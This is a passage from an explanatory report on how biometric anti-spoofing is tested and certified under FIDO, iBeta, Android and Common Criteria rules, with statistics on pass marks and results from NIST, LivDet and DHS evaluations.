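A level therefore means little without the edition of the rulebook that defines it. A Level A result from July 2023 and another from September 2023 may cover different attacks. When a new tool makes an attack easier, laboratories may also keep grading it as harder than it is until the next revision. Common Criteria makes this risk easier to see because it scores identification and exploitation separately, which shows how many points an attack would lose if someone published the method. FIDO's simpler levels don't show this.

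### Whose "Level 1" and "Level 2"?

Level 1 and Level 2 belong to a programme run by iBeta, a US testing laboratory. ISO defines no such levels, although vendors often advertise face recognition products as having passed "ISO Level 1" or "ISO Level 2".

iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), a brochure for customers, contributes to the confusion. It introduces ISO 30107 as a standard that "establishes two main levels" of testing. But its list of frequently asked questions explains that ISO standards set no metrics or limits for certification, and that neither iBeta nor its customers may claim that ISO has certified a product. iBeta follows the test methods in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2017), the edition of the standard in force at the time, but adds its own levels:

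| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fakes | Photos, paper masks, short videos on a screen | Silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation |
| Maximum cost of materials per species | $30 | $300 |
| Species tested | 6 | 5 |
| Presentations, detector alone | 900 | 750 |
| Presentations, whole system | 360 | 300 |
| Successful attacks allowed | 0% | 1% |
| Length of project | 4–6 weeks | 6–8 weeks |

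A product has to complete Level 1 before it can attempt Level 2. The cost limit is a simple measure of effort that a laboratory can check from its receipts. But it doesn't measure skill, since an expert may do more with $30 of materials than a beginner with $300.

iBeta describe their Level 1 as similar to FIDO's Level A, and their Level 2 as similar to Level B. The match is loose. Paper masks and videos are typical of iBeta's Level 1, but FIDO's current rulebook puts them in Level B. Silicone masks are typical of iBeta's Level 2, but FIDO puts them in Level C. Anyone comparing products needs to know which fakes the laboratory used, because the level's name won't tell them. FIDO's certificates add to the confusion with numbered levels of their own, which depend on error rates as well as the attacker's effort.

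### How much rests on expert judgement?

Many of these scores are estimates. The Common Criteria guide estimates from its contributors' experience that finding a working fake finger takes a week, and it describes its ratings as examples rather than absolute values. The examples don't follow the table strictly. The guide gives no points for a job that takes up to three days, although the table gives 1 point for anything between a day and a week. It also gives 5 points for knowledge that falls just short of "sensitive", a value between two steps of the table.

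FIDO's levels also leave room for disagreement. Specialised equipment appears under both B and C, so grading an attack that uses it takes further judgement. The rulebook lists voice mimicry as Level B in its summary table but as Level C in its detailed list.

Small disagreements between evaluators can change a rating. The moulded finger scored 22 against the best of the three readers, including 3 points because exploitation needs a proficient person. If a second evaluator decided that a layman could follow the script, the total would fall to 19 and the reader would lose its Basic rating, even though it would be just as hard to fool.

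The main reply to this objection is that scoring makes the judgement easier to challenge. Others can dispute an evaluator's estimate that finding the fake takes a month more easily than a "difficult" label. Some of the estimates also come from observation. FIDO requires laboratories to report the effort they put into making the fakes and each tester's experience with such attacks. A laboratory that has made a mask knows how long it took, though a beginner might need longer.

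Schemes can also make many of the judgements before a test begins. FIDO lists example species for each level, and its secretariat approves each laboratory's choice and checks that different laboratories use roughly equivalent fakes. BIO-iTC, a group from industry, government, laboratories and universities, goes further for Common Criteria evaluations of devices that unlock with a face or finger. Its *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2021) sets out the evidence an evaluator needs, the steps to follow and the criteria for passing. An evaluator who wants to fail a product that passed every step has to justify the decision. This is meant to make results repeatable and comparable between evaluators.

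These rules can make laboratories agree on a grade, but that grade may still be wrong. If FIDO had left cheap deepfakes in Level C, every laboratory could have applied the list correctly and still overestimated the effort. Few evaluators would dispute that a silicone mask takes more effort than a printed photograph, but it is much less certain whether a moulded finger deserves 19 points or 22. This is a reason to use a few broad levels rather than a long scale of points, as long as laboratories also record the time, skill and equipment behind each grade, so that others can regrade the attack when the tools change.

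## How does a laboratory test become a certificate?

The FIDO Alliance certifies two kinds of biometric product: components for logging in, such as the fingerprint reader in a phone, and remote identity checks, which compare a selfie with the photograph on a passport or driving licence. Both go through almost the same spoofing test. The Alliance's *Resource Documentation* page lists version 4.1 of the rulebook, published in January 2025, as the active edition.

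Under the FIDO Alliance's certification policy (2024), the manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory and gives it the product, a description of exactly what is being tested, and a list of changes a phone maker may make when installing the component, such as putting thicker glass over a sensor. The laboratory tries one ordinary transaction and one attack to check that the product works with its equipment. The Alliance's secretariat, a group of experts who oversee the evaluations, must then approve the test plan before testing begins.

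### 210 fakes and 2,100 attacks

The spoofing test itself runs as follows:

1. The manufacturer sets the matching threshold, which then stays fixed.
2. The laboratory enrols 15 volunteers of varied age and gender.
3. It chooses six Level A species of fake and eight Level B species. Four of the Level B species must suit the product's particular technology, so the laboratory needs access to the product to design them.
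4. It makes one fake of each species for each volunteer, which comes to 14 × 15 = 210 instruments.
5. It checks that the fakes are good enough to count.
6. An operator carries out ten transactions with each fake, which makes 150 per species and 2,100 in total.

A transaction should last no more than 30 seconds, so the attacks alone can take up to 17.5 hours. None of the attacks uses a Level C fake, so a product can receive a certificate even if a silicone mask gets past it every time.

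Step 5 prevents badly made fakes from making a product look secure. A smudged fingerprint cast that no reader would match scores 0% against every product, with or without presentation attack detection (PAD). The laboratory can check a fake by presenting it to another biometric system that has no PAD and seeing whether it matches the volunteer. For fingerprints, it can also calculate a standard image-quality score. Android's test guide has the same requirement, and all results from a species are invalid if its fakes could not pass with PAD switched off.

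If a product doesn't react to a material at all, FIDO's rules let the laboratory stop after three instruments and record a spoof acceptance rate of 0% for that species. This can happen when, for example, a sensor relies on electrical contact and the material doesn't conduct. The laboratory has to report the tests it skipped, but the product passes for that species after far fewer than 150 attacks.

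The laboratory must also send the manufacturer the recipes and materials for the fakes "well in advance of testing". The manufacturer could use them to train its detector, and the product might then do worse against a recipe that was not in the training. The FIDO Alliance also excludes some easy ways to get a good copy. A laboratory may lift a volunteer's fingerprint from a surface or scan it, but may not press the finger into a mould, the method used in the Common Criteria example above.

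### The pass marks

The number of successful attacks decides whether a login component passes, and at which of four "BioLevels". The plus sign marks a more thorough test of ordinary recognition errors:

| | BioLevel 1 | BioLevel 1+ | BioLevel 2 | BioLevel 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest spoof acceptance rate for any species | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |
| Successes allowed in 150 attacks | 22 | 22 | 10 | 10 |
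| Volunteers for the FAR and FRR tests | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| FAR limit in the laboratory | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| FRR limit in the laboratory | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |

The limit applies to each species separately, so 11 successes with one kind of gelatin finger rule out BioLevel 2 even if every attack with the other 13 species fails.

Version 4.1 contradicts itself about the false accept rate (FAR). Its table of levels, which this report follows, requires 1 in 10,000 at BioLevels 1+ and 2+, but a later paragraph requires it at BioLevels 2 and 2+. The table must be right, because BioLevel 2 needs only 25 volunteers, who form 300 pairs of different people, far too few to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000. At BioLevels 1 and 2, the manufacturer has to support that figure with its own test data. Buyers of a BioLevel 2 product are therefore relying on an independent laboratory for the spoofing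 results, but mostly on the manufacturer for how often strangers get in.

Remote identity checks must meet the 7% limit for each species and a second limit of 4% across all attacks, or 84 successes in 2,100. Ten successes with every species would meet the first limit but exceed the second, because they would total 140. The service must also limit each user to five transactions.

The pass marks have become stricter over time. A draft from January 2018 required rates below 20% for five of six Level A species and three of four Level B species, and below 50% for the others. The Alliance lowered the limit to 7% in 2020, then added the 15% level in 2021 for products that could not meet the 7% limit.

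### How much can 150 attacks show?

Ten successes in 150 attacks give a measured rate of 6.7%, but another 150 attacks on the same product would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured share, n is the number of attacks, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For ten successes in 150 attacks, the range is about 4% to 12%. For 22 successes, the most that BioLevel 1 allows, it is about 10% to 21%. Both ranges are valid only if the attacks are independent.

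A product that just passes could therefore have a true rate well above the limit. But passing with all 14 species is harder than passing with one. The next table shows the chances for an imaginary product with the same true rate for every species, again assuming independent attacks:

| True spoof acceptance rate | Chance of passing with one species | Chance of passing with all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 92% |
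| 4% | 96% | 57% |
| 5% | 87% | 14% |
| 7% | 52% | 0.01% |

A manufacturer who wants to be fairly sure of a BioLevel 2 certificate needs a true rate of about 3%, less than half the pass mark. The FIDO Alliance expects manufacturers to aim for much stricter targets than the official ones so that they don't fail by chance. A product is more likely to pass if its weakness is limited to one species. If that species has a true rate of 10% and the others almost never succeed, the product still passes about one time in nine.

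The Alliance is more careful with the ordinary error rates than with spoofing. For the FAR and the false reject rate (FRR), the laboratory calculates an upper bound at 80% confidence, and that bound must be below the limit. For spoofing, the laboratory only compares the measured rate with the 7% limit. If the same 80% rule applied, a species could succeed only about seven times in 150 and still pass, instead of ten.

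**When no attack succeeds.** The Wilson interval also covers this case, but there is a simpler method, called the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

If all 150 attacks with a species fail, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 2%, but it can't conclude that the fake never works. The 2% is 3 divided by 150. For 80% confidence, the 3 becomes 1.61, and the bound falls to about 1.1%.

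The operator uses each fake ten times against the same volunteer's enrolment, so the 150 attacks are 15 groups of ten. If a cast came out well, or a volunteer's face is easy to imitate, the same attack will probably keep succeeding, and the tenth try then adds much less information than the first.

In the extreme case, one volunteer's fake works all ten times and the other 14 fakes never work. The laboratory still records ten successes in 150, or 6.7%, but it has only 15 independent results, one of them a success, so the Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 30%. Likewise, if no attack succeeds, the rule of three applies to 15 results instead of 150, and the upper bound rises from 2% to 20%.

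The truth is probably between the two extremes, and a laboratory could show where by reporting the successes for each volunteer. Buyers would also learn what kind of weakness the product has. A rate of 6.7% could mean that every owner faces a small risk from each attack, or that one owner in 15 has no protection from that fake. Repeated attempts help the attacker only in the first case.

The FIDO Alliance already uses bootstrapping, a statistical method that can handle data grouped in this way, for the FAR and FRR. A computer draws a new group of volunteers at random from the original ones, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws from each person's transactions and calculates the error rate. After at least 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much the rate depends on who happened to take part. The rulebook doesn't require this for the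 spoof acceptance rate, where having only 15 volunteers makes the problem worse.

### How Android looks for the best attack

Android's test has two phases. In the first, called calibration, the tester looks for the most effective way to present a fake to the particular phone. In the second, the tester uses only that method and counts the successes.

For a printed photograph, the tester might cut around the face, bend the paper at the cheeks to suggest depth, and cut holes for their own eyes in case the phone checks for blinking. Changing the lighting, smudging the lens or turning the phone sideways can also help. The tester then places the fake 20 to 80 cm from the phone and moves it up, down, left and right in steps of ten degrees, recording each position that unlocks the phone. The tester uses the most reliable position in the second phase.

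The tester repeats this search for every species. Because the second phase uses new attacks, a position that succeeded by luck during the search doesn't inflate the final rate.

In FIDO's test, the laboratory looks for a product's weaknesses mainly through its choice of fakes, since half the Level B species must suit the product. For each fake, FIDO recommends varying the ten transactions naturally instead of repeating the most successful angle. The same phone could therefore score worse against the same photograph under Android's method, which is closer to what a patient attacker would do after practising on a phone of the same model.

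Android recommends a margin of error of five percentage points, so that a measured 7% means a true rate between 2% and 12%. To get that margin, it recommends 385 attacks per person, or about 32 hours of testing with ten people. But 385 is the number needed when the rate is near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Near 7%, about 100 independent attacks would give the same margin, and the guide's minimum of ten attacks on each of ten people already totals 100. Hundreds more attacks on the same ten people wouldn't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing so few people.

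### Three classes and a 40% allowance

Android's compatibility rules, which manufacturers have to meet, sort biometrics into three classes. Class 3, formerly called "strong", is the most secure:

| Highest spoof acceptance rate | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All species together | 30% | 20% | 7% |
| Level A species | 30% | 20% | 7% |
| Level B species | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Any single species | 40% | 40% | 40% |

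All three classes also require a FAR below 1 in 50,000. Classes 2 and 3 must protect the path from sensor to decision, so that someone who has taken over the phone's operating system can't feed in false data.

Because of the difference in the table's last row, "7%" here means something different from FIDO's 7%. Suppose a laboratory attacks a phone 100 times with each of six Level A species and eight Level B species. Each Level A species succeeds twice, seven of the Level B species succeed five times each, and the eighth succeeds 40 times. The overall rate is 87 in 1,400, or 6.2%, with rates of 2% for Level A and 9.4% for Level B. The phone qualifies for Class 3, although an attacker who knows about the eighth species would succeed in 40% of attacks. FIDO would not certify this phone even at its lowest level, because the eighth species' 40% rate exceeds the 15% limit.

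Android "strongly recommends" that no single species exceed 7% in Class 3. Following this recommendation would close the gap, but a manufacturer can ignore it. The 40% allowance may be a compromise to keep one unusual material from disqualifying an otherwise good sensor. FIDO's limit on every species is more useful to a buyer worried about deliberate attacks.

### When is a 7% rate good enough?

Whether a 7% spoofing success rate is acceptable on a phone depends on what the biometric can unlock, how long it works without a PIN, and what else the attacker has to do.

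Android's *Biometrics* page sets out what each class can unlock, and the compatibility rules add the time limits:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the screen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm identity to apps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Release protected keys to apps | No | No | Yes |
| Longest time before the phone asks for a PIN or password | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Extra check after 4 idle hours or 3 failed tries | Yes | Yes | No |

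The protected keys are secret codes in the phone's secure hardware, which apps can use to approve sensitive actions such as payments. According to Biometric Update, Google says contactless payments above £45 require a Class 3 unlock. A thief who fools a weaker biometric can therefore open the phone, but that unlock won't approve a large contactless payment. The thief may still be able to see messages and photographs. If the biometric's spoof acceptance rate is above 7%, the manufacturer has to warn users of the risks.

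The time limits make an attacker's preparation harder. A Level B fake can take up to a week to make, but a Class 3 phone requires a PIN at least every 72 hours, so a thief who needs longer than that has to make the fake before stealing the phone. A Class 1 or 2 phone gives the thief even less time, because it requires a PIN or a Class 3 biometric after four idle hours.

Limits on failed tries help less than one might expect. Class 3 is exempt from the three-try rule and may allow up to 20 failed tries, with a wait of at least 90 seconds, before the phone demands a PIN. If each try had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 77% of the time. Tries with the same fake are probably far from independent, so the real figure should be lower, but a per-attack rate of 7% doesn't mean that 93% of determined thieves fail. Manufacturers can set a lower limit on tries,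 and they should do so for a product with a rate near 7%.

A thief who runs out of biometric attempts can still try to guess the PIN. Android Authority reports that Android 17 cuts the number of wrong guesses allowed on supported phones from as many as 1,800 over five years to 20. Twenty guesses cover 0.2% of the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs, although people often choose predictable ones. Under the old limit, a strong biometric could have been harder to defeat than the PIN.

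The need to hold the phone probably matters most. The attacker has to steal or borrow a particular phone, obtain its owner's face or fingerprint, and make a fake good enough to work. A fake that opens one phone won't open the next, because the next owner has a different face or fingerprint. The 7% also applies only to attackers who have already done this work, so the share of lost phones that someone opens with a fake should be much smaller. Remote identity checks lack this protection because an attacker can try them from anywhere, which is a good reason for FIDO's additional 4% limit on them.

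### Where the 7% came from

Mohan explained in 2018 that most fingerprint sensors then had a spoof acceptance rate of about 7%, which Google took as a starting point for other biometrics. He added that Google could lower the limit as sensors improved, but eight years later it is still 7% for Class 3.

In 2023, Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* collected criticism from the industry. Frances Zelazny, chief executive of Anonybit, called the permitted rate "very very high". Jay Meier of FaceTec called it "laughably bad" and said that describing it as strong security "should qualify as fraudulent". According to the article, strong protection should mean a rate closer to 1%. Both companies sell biometric security, so they have an interest in making built-in biometrics look weak.

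The article describes Google's limit as an APCER, the detector's own error rate, but Android's limit applies to the whole phone. A 1% APCER limit therefore isn't simply seven times stricter than a 7% limit on spoof acceptance.

The critics have a good point about the label. A phone that accepts 7% of fakes and one that accepts 0.5% are both Class 3, so buyers can't tell them apart by class, and a manufacturer gains nothing under Android's rules by improving from one to the other. Mohan's reason for the number is also a weak security argument, because it describes what sensors could do in 2018 rather than how much risk a phone's owner should accept. It made sense for introducing a limit that existing products could meet, but such a limit needs regular tightening.

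Some products do much better than the 7% limit. FF News reports that a biometric product from ELAN had a spoof acceptance rate below 1% over 2,100 transactions in a FIDO test. The most successful species of fake could still have had a much higher rate. Fewer than 21 attacks succeeded in total, but up to ten of them could have used the same species, which would give that species a rate of 6.7%.

### Who sees the result?

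The laboratory sends its report to the manufacturer first and then to the Alliance, and may not show it to anyone else. The manufacturer can publish it but doesn't have to. The report includes the rate for the most successful species, the number of attacks and the effort that went into the fakes, which a buyer would need to judge the product.

The secretariat reviews the report and can approve it, reject it or ask for clarification. The certificate then names the product and version, the type of biometric, the test environment, the edition of the rules, the level achieved and that level's spoofing limit. So a product with no successful attacks and one with ten successful attacks per species can receive the same BioLevel 2 certificate. The FIDO Alliance lists certified products publicly unless the certification is confidential.

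The Alliance also runs a database that online services can consult automatically when someone logs in. It lists the biometric level and the manufacturer's own FAR and FRR. As on Android, a service can use the test result to limit what a weaker biometric is allowed to do. A bank, for example, might let a customer check a balance but not transfer money. However, manufacturers don't have to submit their products to the database.

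Android's results are even less visible. Biometric Update reports that devices need independent testing of their spoof acceptance rate, and manufacturers must submit a compliance report. Google recommends, but doesn't require, that manufacturers tell users which class a biometric belongs to.

A certificate covers only the product as tested. Any hardware change that affects biometric performance requires a new certification. If the manufacturer of a login component changes the matching software but keeps the same sensor, the laboratory can test the new software on stored samples from the earlier test. The manufacturer must never have had access to those samples, because it could have tuned the software to them.

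If the secretariat learns of a problem, it can demand a retest and suspend the certificate. It removes a suspended product from the public list but doesn't announce the suspension. A suspension of more than 180 days can lead to revocation.

Certificates for remote identity checks expire after three years, with a six-month grace period to complete a new test. Certificates for phone components have no expiry date, and a new edition of the rulebook applies only to new certifications and retests. A fingerprint or face component certified before August 2023 can therefore still hold a valid certificate today. The laboratory may never have tested such a face component with a deepfake.

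## How well do certified spoofing rates hold outside the test?

A laboratory measures a spoof acceptance rate with particular fakes, testers and devices, usually in a well-lit room. Attackers use other fakes, and owners also use their phones in the dark. A certified rate is useful to a buyer only if it stays about the same under these conditions.

### Why the rates may not carry over

Ordinary error rates hold fairly well outside the test. A laboratory can recruit volunteers who resemble a product's future users, and ISO/IEC expect a completely different group of volunteers to produce much the same rates. A laboratory can't draw a representative sample of fakes, because nobody has a complete list of them.

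Suppose 10,000 species of fake finger are possible and 100 of them reliably defeat a certain reader. FIDO's test uses 14 species, and a laboratory that picked 14 at random would have an 87% chance of missing all 100. Real laboratories should do better, because they choose fakes that have worked before and design some for the product they are testing. But they can only try species they know or can invent.

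ISO/IEC warn that spoofing rates measured with one set of fakes may not hold for other fakes. The rate also depends on the tester. Practice with a material could raise it, and the pressure on the sensor, the position of the fake and the person holding it can also change it. According to the standard, a rate above zero proves only that the fake can succeed.

Slight changes to a product's hardware or software can also make earlier measurements useless. The laboratory usually can't replay old attacks against the new version, because many detectors use extra sensors and recording all their signals is generally impractical.

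The standard doesn't estimate how large these differences are. Public tests that run many products against the same fakes give some idea.

### Unfamiliar fakes

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's test of 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers. Each algorithm had to classify an image as a real face or an attack, using the image alone. NIST used about 21,000 presentations of real faces and 20,000 attacks of nine types. It chose attacks that were already public knowledge but didn't tell developers which ones, to discourage them from tuning their software to the test. It later named only the attacks that several developers' algorithms could detect well.

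The next table covers attempts to impersonate someone else. Each algorithm's threshold was strict enough to flag 1% of real faces, and the ranking is separate for each type of attack:

| Type of attack | Missed by the best algorithm | By the fifth best | By the tenth best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Photo or screen, edges cropped out | 0.5% | 3.1% | 6% |
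| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 16% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 42% | 59% |

These are the ten best of 82 results, so most developers did worse. A low miss rate against silicone masks did not guarantee a low rate against other attacks. The algorithm that caught every mask missed 13% of type 1 attacks and 19% of type 4. When set to stop 99% of type 4 attacks, even the best algorithm wrongly flagged 20% of real faces.

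The first two rows of the table show the same photographs and screens. The first version usually showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. When NIST cropped these out, every algorithm made more errors. Some had probably learned to recognise the edges and hands as well as the fake face. An attacker could remove the same clues by holding the photograph closer to the camera.

Miss rates also depended on the algorithm's task. NIST separately tested 27 of the algorithms on detecting people who wanted to avoid recognition, reusing the impersonation images because someone who looks like another person is also hiding their own identity. One of Cyberlink's algorithms missed 1% of the silicone masks on the impersonation task and 60% of the same images on the evasion task. Both functions wrongly flagged 1% of real faces. A buyer who knew the product's result for only one task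 could be badly wrong about the other.

NIST's miss rates show how much a result can depend on the choice of fake, but they don't predict how certified phones would perform. NIST tested software that works on ordinary images, and a phone with a depth camera or infrared light has more information and may do better.

Fingerprint detectors have the same weakness. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest round of a fingerprint competition that began in 2009. For the first time, the organisers supplied no training data, so entrants had to prepare for fakes they hadn't seen. Three entrants submitted software for ordinary contact readers: the companies Dermalog and JIIOV, and the Brazilian university UNIFESP.

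The organisers made some fakes in the traditional way, with the owner's cooperation. They made others with a method called ScreenSpoof, which starts from a photograph of a fingerprint left on a phone's screen. The organisers turn the photograph into a mould and cast a fake finger from it. They tested both kinds on two readers:

| Detector | Reader | Traditional fakes missed | ScreenSpoof fakes missed | Real fingers flagged |
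|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermalog | Dermalog | 1.2% | 40.3% | 1.8% |
| Dermalog | Green Bit | 3.3% | 57.5% | 0.9% |
| JIIOV | Dermalog | 7.1% | 46.2% | 0.9% |
| JIIOV | Green Bit | 6.6% | 48.8% | 1.8% |
| UNIFESP | Dermalog | 8.2% | 13.2% | 13.3% |
| UNIFESP | Green Bit | 15.4% | 28.1% | 2.2% |

Dermalog trained its detector partly on its own images from the same model of reader, but the detector still missed 40% of the ScreenSpoof fakes on that reader. The ScreenSpoof and traditional fakes used partly different materials, so the way the organisers copied the fingerprint may not explain the whole difference. The cause hardly matters to a buyer, because a laboratory that used only the traditional fakes would have reported a miss rate of 1.2%.

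The ScreenSpoof fakes also fooled JIIOV's complete system more often, which has to match the fingerprint as well as detect fakes. It accepted about 5% of traditional fakes on the Dermalog reader and 26% of ScreenSpoof fakes. UNIFESP's complete system accepted only 0.2% of all fakes, but it was nearly useless because it also rejected 99.7% of genuine fingerprints.

ScreenSpoof is also closer to a real theft, since the owner doesn't have to help. FIDO bans pressing the owner's finger into a mould, so its test is more realistic than the traditional half of LivDet. But LivDet isn't a certification scheme, as the University of Cagliari, one of its organisers, makes clear, so its results can't show what share of certified readers has this weakness.

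### Different phones and darker rooms

LivDet also held a contest for contactless software, which reads fingerprints from phone camera pictures. Dermalog submitted the only entry. On two iPhones and a Samsung Galaxy, it flagged at most 1.4% of real fingers as fake and missed at most 4.4% of fakes. On a Huawei phone, it missed only 0.1% of fakes but flagged 93% of real fingers. The software's training data had included images from the other phones but apparently none from the Huawei. Someone who saw only the attack results would have thought the Huawei was the most secure of the four phones.

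Lighting can have a similar effect on face detectors. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial products for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), eight of them already in use. The manufacturers had set their products to refuse 1% of real users. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers photographed themselves with three phones. All used an app that took the picture automatically, and about half also took pictures with staff guidance, in office light and in near darkness.

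| | Office light, with staff | Automatic capture | Low light, with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products that refused under 3% of real users on every phone | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Average refusal rate | 4% | 8% | 14% |
| Highest refusal rate for one product on one phone | 44% | 39% | 66% |

The product with the 66% rate refused nobody in office light. In low light, it refused 66% of users on an iPhone 14, 38% on a Google Pixel 7 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Only one of the nine products stayed below 3% throughout. Howard and colleagues estimate that a typical product that refuses 1.4% of users in office light would refuse 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light.

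The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether darkness makes fakes more successful. It does suggest an indirect risk, because a bank whose customers keep getting refused may ask for a looser threshold than the one the laboratory tested.

### The same companies in different tests

DHS has also tested face detectors with attacks, in two rounds. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* describes the first, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, which included 21 products. Six were active, requiring the user to do something such as blink or turn their head, and 15 were passive, using only the picture or video. According to ID R&D's *IDLive Face*, a vendor's page, the evaluation consisted of 600 tests with genuine users and 1,200 attacks. DHS sorted its fakes into classes A, B and C, from simple to sophisticated, and wanted products to miss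 fewer than 3% of attacks and refuse fewer than 3% of real users.

Two active and two passive products stopped every attack. But the active products refused between 3.5% and 58.6% of real users, so none met the refusal target. DHS counted each active product once on an iPhone and once on an Android phone, for 12 combinations. Ten of these met the target against class A fakes, but only six did against classes B and C. Older users had a significantly higher refusal rate in ten of the 12.

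The second round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, tested six active and 12 passive products. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive products refused few enough real users, but only one stopped enough attacks. That product, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and refused under 0.5% of real users. Among the active products, Idemia's missed 3.3% of attacks and refused 4.8% of real users.

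Paravision (2026) announced that its product had outperformed the best active system in security. The claim holds against Idemia's product, the only active one to meet every threshold. But another active product stopped every attack and failed to qualify only because it refused about 6% of real users, one percentage point over the limit. For a bank that loses a lot of money to fraud, that product might be the best of the 18.

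Harder fakes weren't always more successful. *Biometric Update*'s "Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track" reports that Aware's passive product stopped every class C attack. Yet Paravision's was the only passive product to meet the overall attack threshold, so Aware's must have let through too many simpler fakes. A laboratory therefore has to test every tier, because a product that stops harder fakes can still miss simpler ones.

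DHS anonymised the products, but some companies have identified their own. Their results can be compared across tests:

| Share of attacks missed | iBeta Level 2 | First DHS round | Second DHS round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 0% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Idemia (active) | Not given | 0% | 3.3% |

Idemia did better than Paravision in the first DHS round and worse in the second. The products or the fakes may have changed between rounds, so neither company necessarily got better or worse at detecting the same attacks. Still, a buyer's ranking of the two would have depended on which round they relied on.

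Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* and *Why DHS RIVTD Matters, and What to Ask Your Liveness Vendor* report the company's first two results, which come close to showing what happens when a product that has passed a commercial test is tested against different fakes. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0% and 3.3%. If iBeta made the 750 presentations its brochure lists for a Level 2 test of a detector, the rule of three puts the true rate against those fakes below 0.4%, assuming independent attacks. The gap more plausibly comes from differences in the fakes, phones, settings or product versions.

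Such a gap doesn't mean that iBeta made a mistake, because a laboratory's pass covers only the fakes it tried. Also, 3.3% would be well within FIDO's limit of 7% if it applied to every species. A video of someone fooling a certified phone also proves little, because a certificate that allows ten successes in 150 attacks already allows for some successful attacks. To show that the certified rate was wrong, someone would have to repeat the attack many times on the same version of the product, with a species that the laboratory had tested.

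iBeta's passes also leave out something buyers need. Paravision point out that iBeta's public letters confirm only that a product passed, and that the limit on refusing real users is often 15%. A manufacturer could pass with a strict setting that refuses one user in seven, then sell the product with a looser one. Paravision's own product refused nobody in its Level 2 test, so this isn't a criticism of that result. The company did well in the DHS tests and has an interest in promoting them, but the point about refusals is sound.

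### Attacks that bypass the sensor

PAD tests don't cover biometric data injection, because the false image or video never passes through the sensor. An attacker can inject it with a virtual camera, which is software that an app treats as a real camera. Ngan and colleagues explain that virtual and real cameras can be hard to tell apart on personal devices. NIST left injection attacks out of its test.

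Injecting pictures is most dangerous in remote identity checks, because the attacker can use their own phone or computer and modify it for as long as they like. They don't need to make a physical fake, and can reuse the same software against many victims. By contrast, an attacker has to take control of someone else's phone before injecting a picture into it, and Android's two higher classes require protection against this.

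A good PAD result is weak evidence that a detector will stop injected videos. It might stop the deepfake videos in FIDO's tests by detecting the edge of the screen that shows them, the screen's reflections or its pixel pattern. These clues are absent when an attacker injects the same videos directly. NIST's cropped photographs removed only one kind of clue, and every algorithm did worse on them.

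Injection also lets an attacker change individual pixels. Orrù and colleagues tried this with images of fake fingers. They trained their own detector, calculated small changes that would make it accept the fakes, and gave the altered images to the competition's detectors without using any knowledge of how those detectors worked inside. On one material, JIIOV's miss rate rose from 31% to 78%, while UNIFESP's fell from 27% to 1%. Dermalog's software often couldn't process the altered images, which in practice would stop the attack. The organisers call their method relatively naive and expect better attacks to be more effective.

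The FIDO Alliance's rulebook defines injection attack detection, but the only biometric functions it lists for laboratory testing are matching and PAD. For remote identity checks, manufacturers have to document their defences against injection, but laboratories do not yet have to test them. A face product can therefore be certified for remote use without an independent test of what may be its most serious weakness.

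The European specification for such tests, CEN/TS 18099, appeared in 2024. In October of that year, the French standards body AFNOR proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), the proposal sent to national standards bodies for a vote, includes a draft that separates two parts of an attack:

- **The method** is how the attacker gets false data into the system, for example with a virtual camera. Defences include detecting virtual cameras and securing the channel that carries the data.
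- **The instrument** is the false data itself, such as a deepfake. Defences include looking for traces of manipulation and asking the user to do something unpredictable.

The separation is useful because either part of the attack can improve without the other. A better deepfake doesn't help an attacker who can't get it into the system, and a new injection method can make an old deepfake useful again. PAD can also help defend against the instrument, but laboratories following the draft wouldn't carry out any presentation attacks. A buyer of a remote identity check would therefore need two evaluations, one for presentation attacks and one for injection attacks.

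The draft grades attacks much as Common Criteria does, rating identification and exploitation separately. It adds degree of scrutiny to BEAT's six factors. It also requires tests with real users, which should expose a product that stops injection by refusing nearly everyone.

The proposal called for the last full draft by January 2026 and publication in July 2027. The document was still a working draft in mid-2026, so it is probably running late. Until it is finished, laboratories can use the European specification, but a FIDO certificate won't show whether a laboratory has used it.

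### What a certificate still tells a buyer

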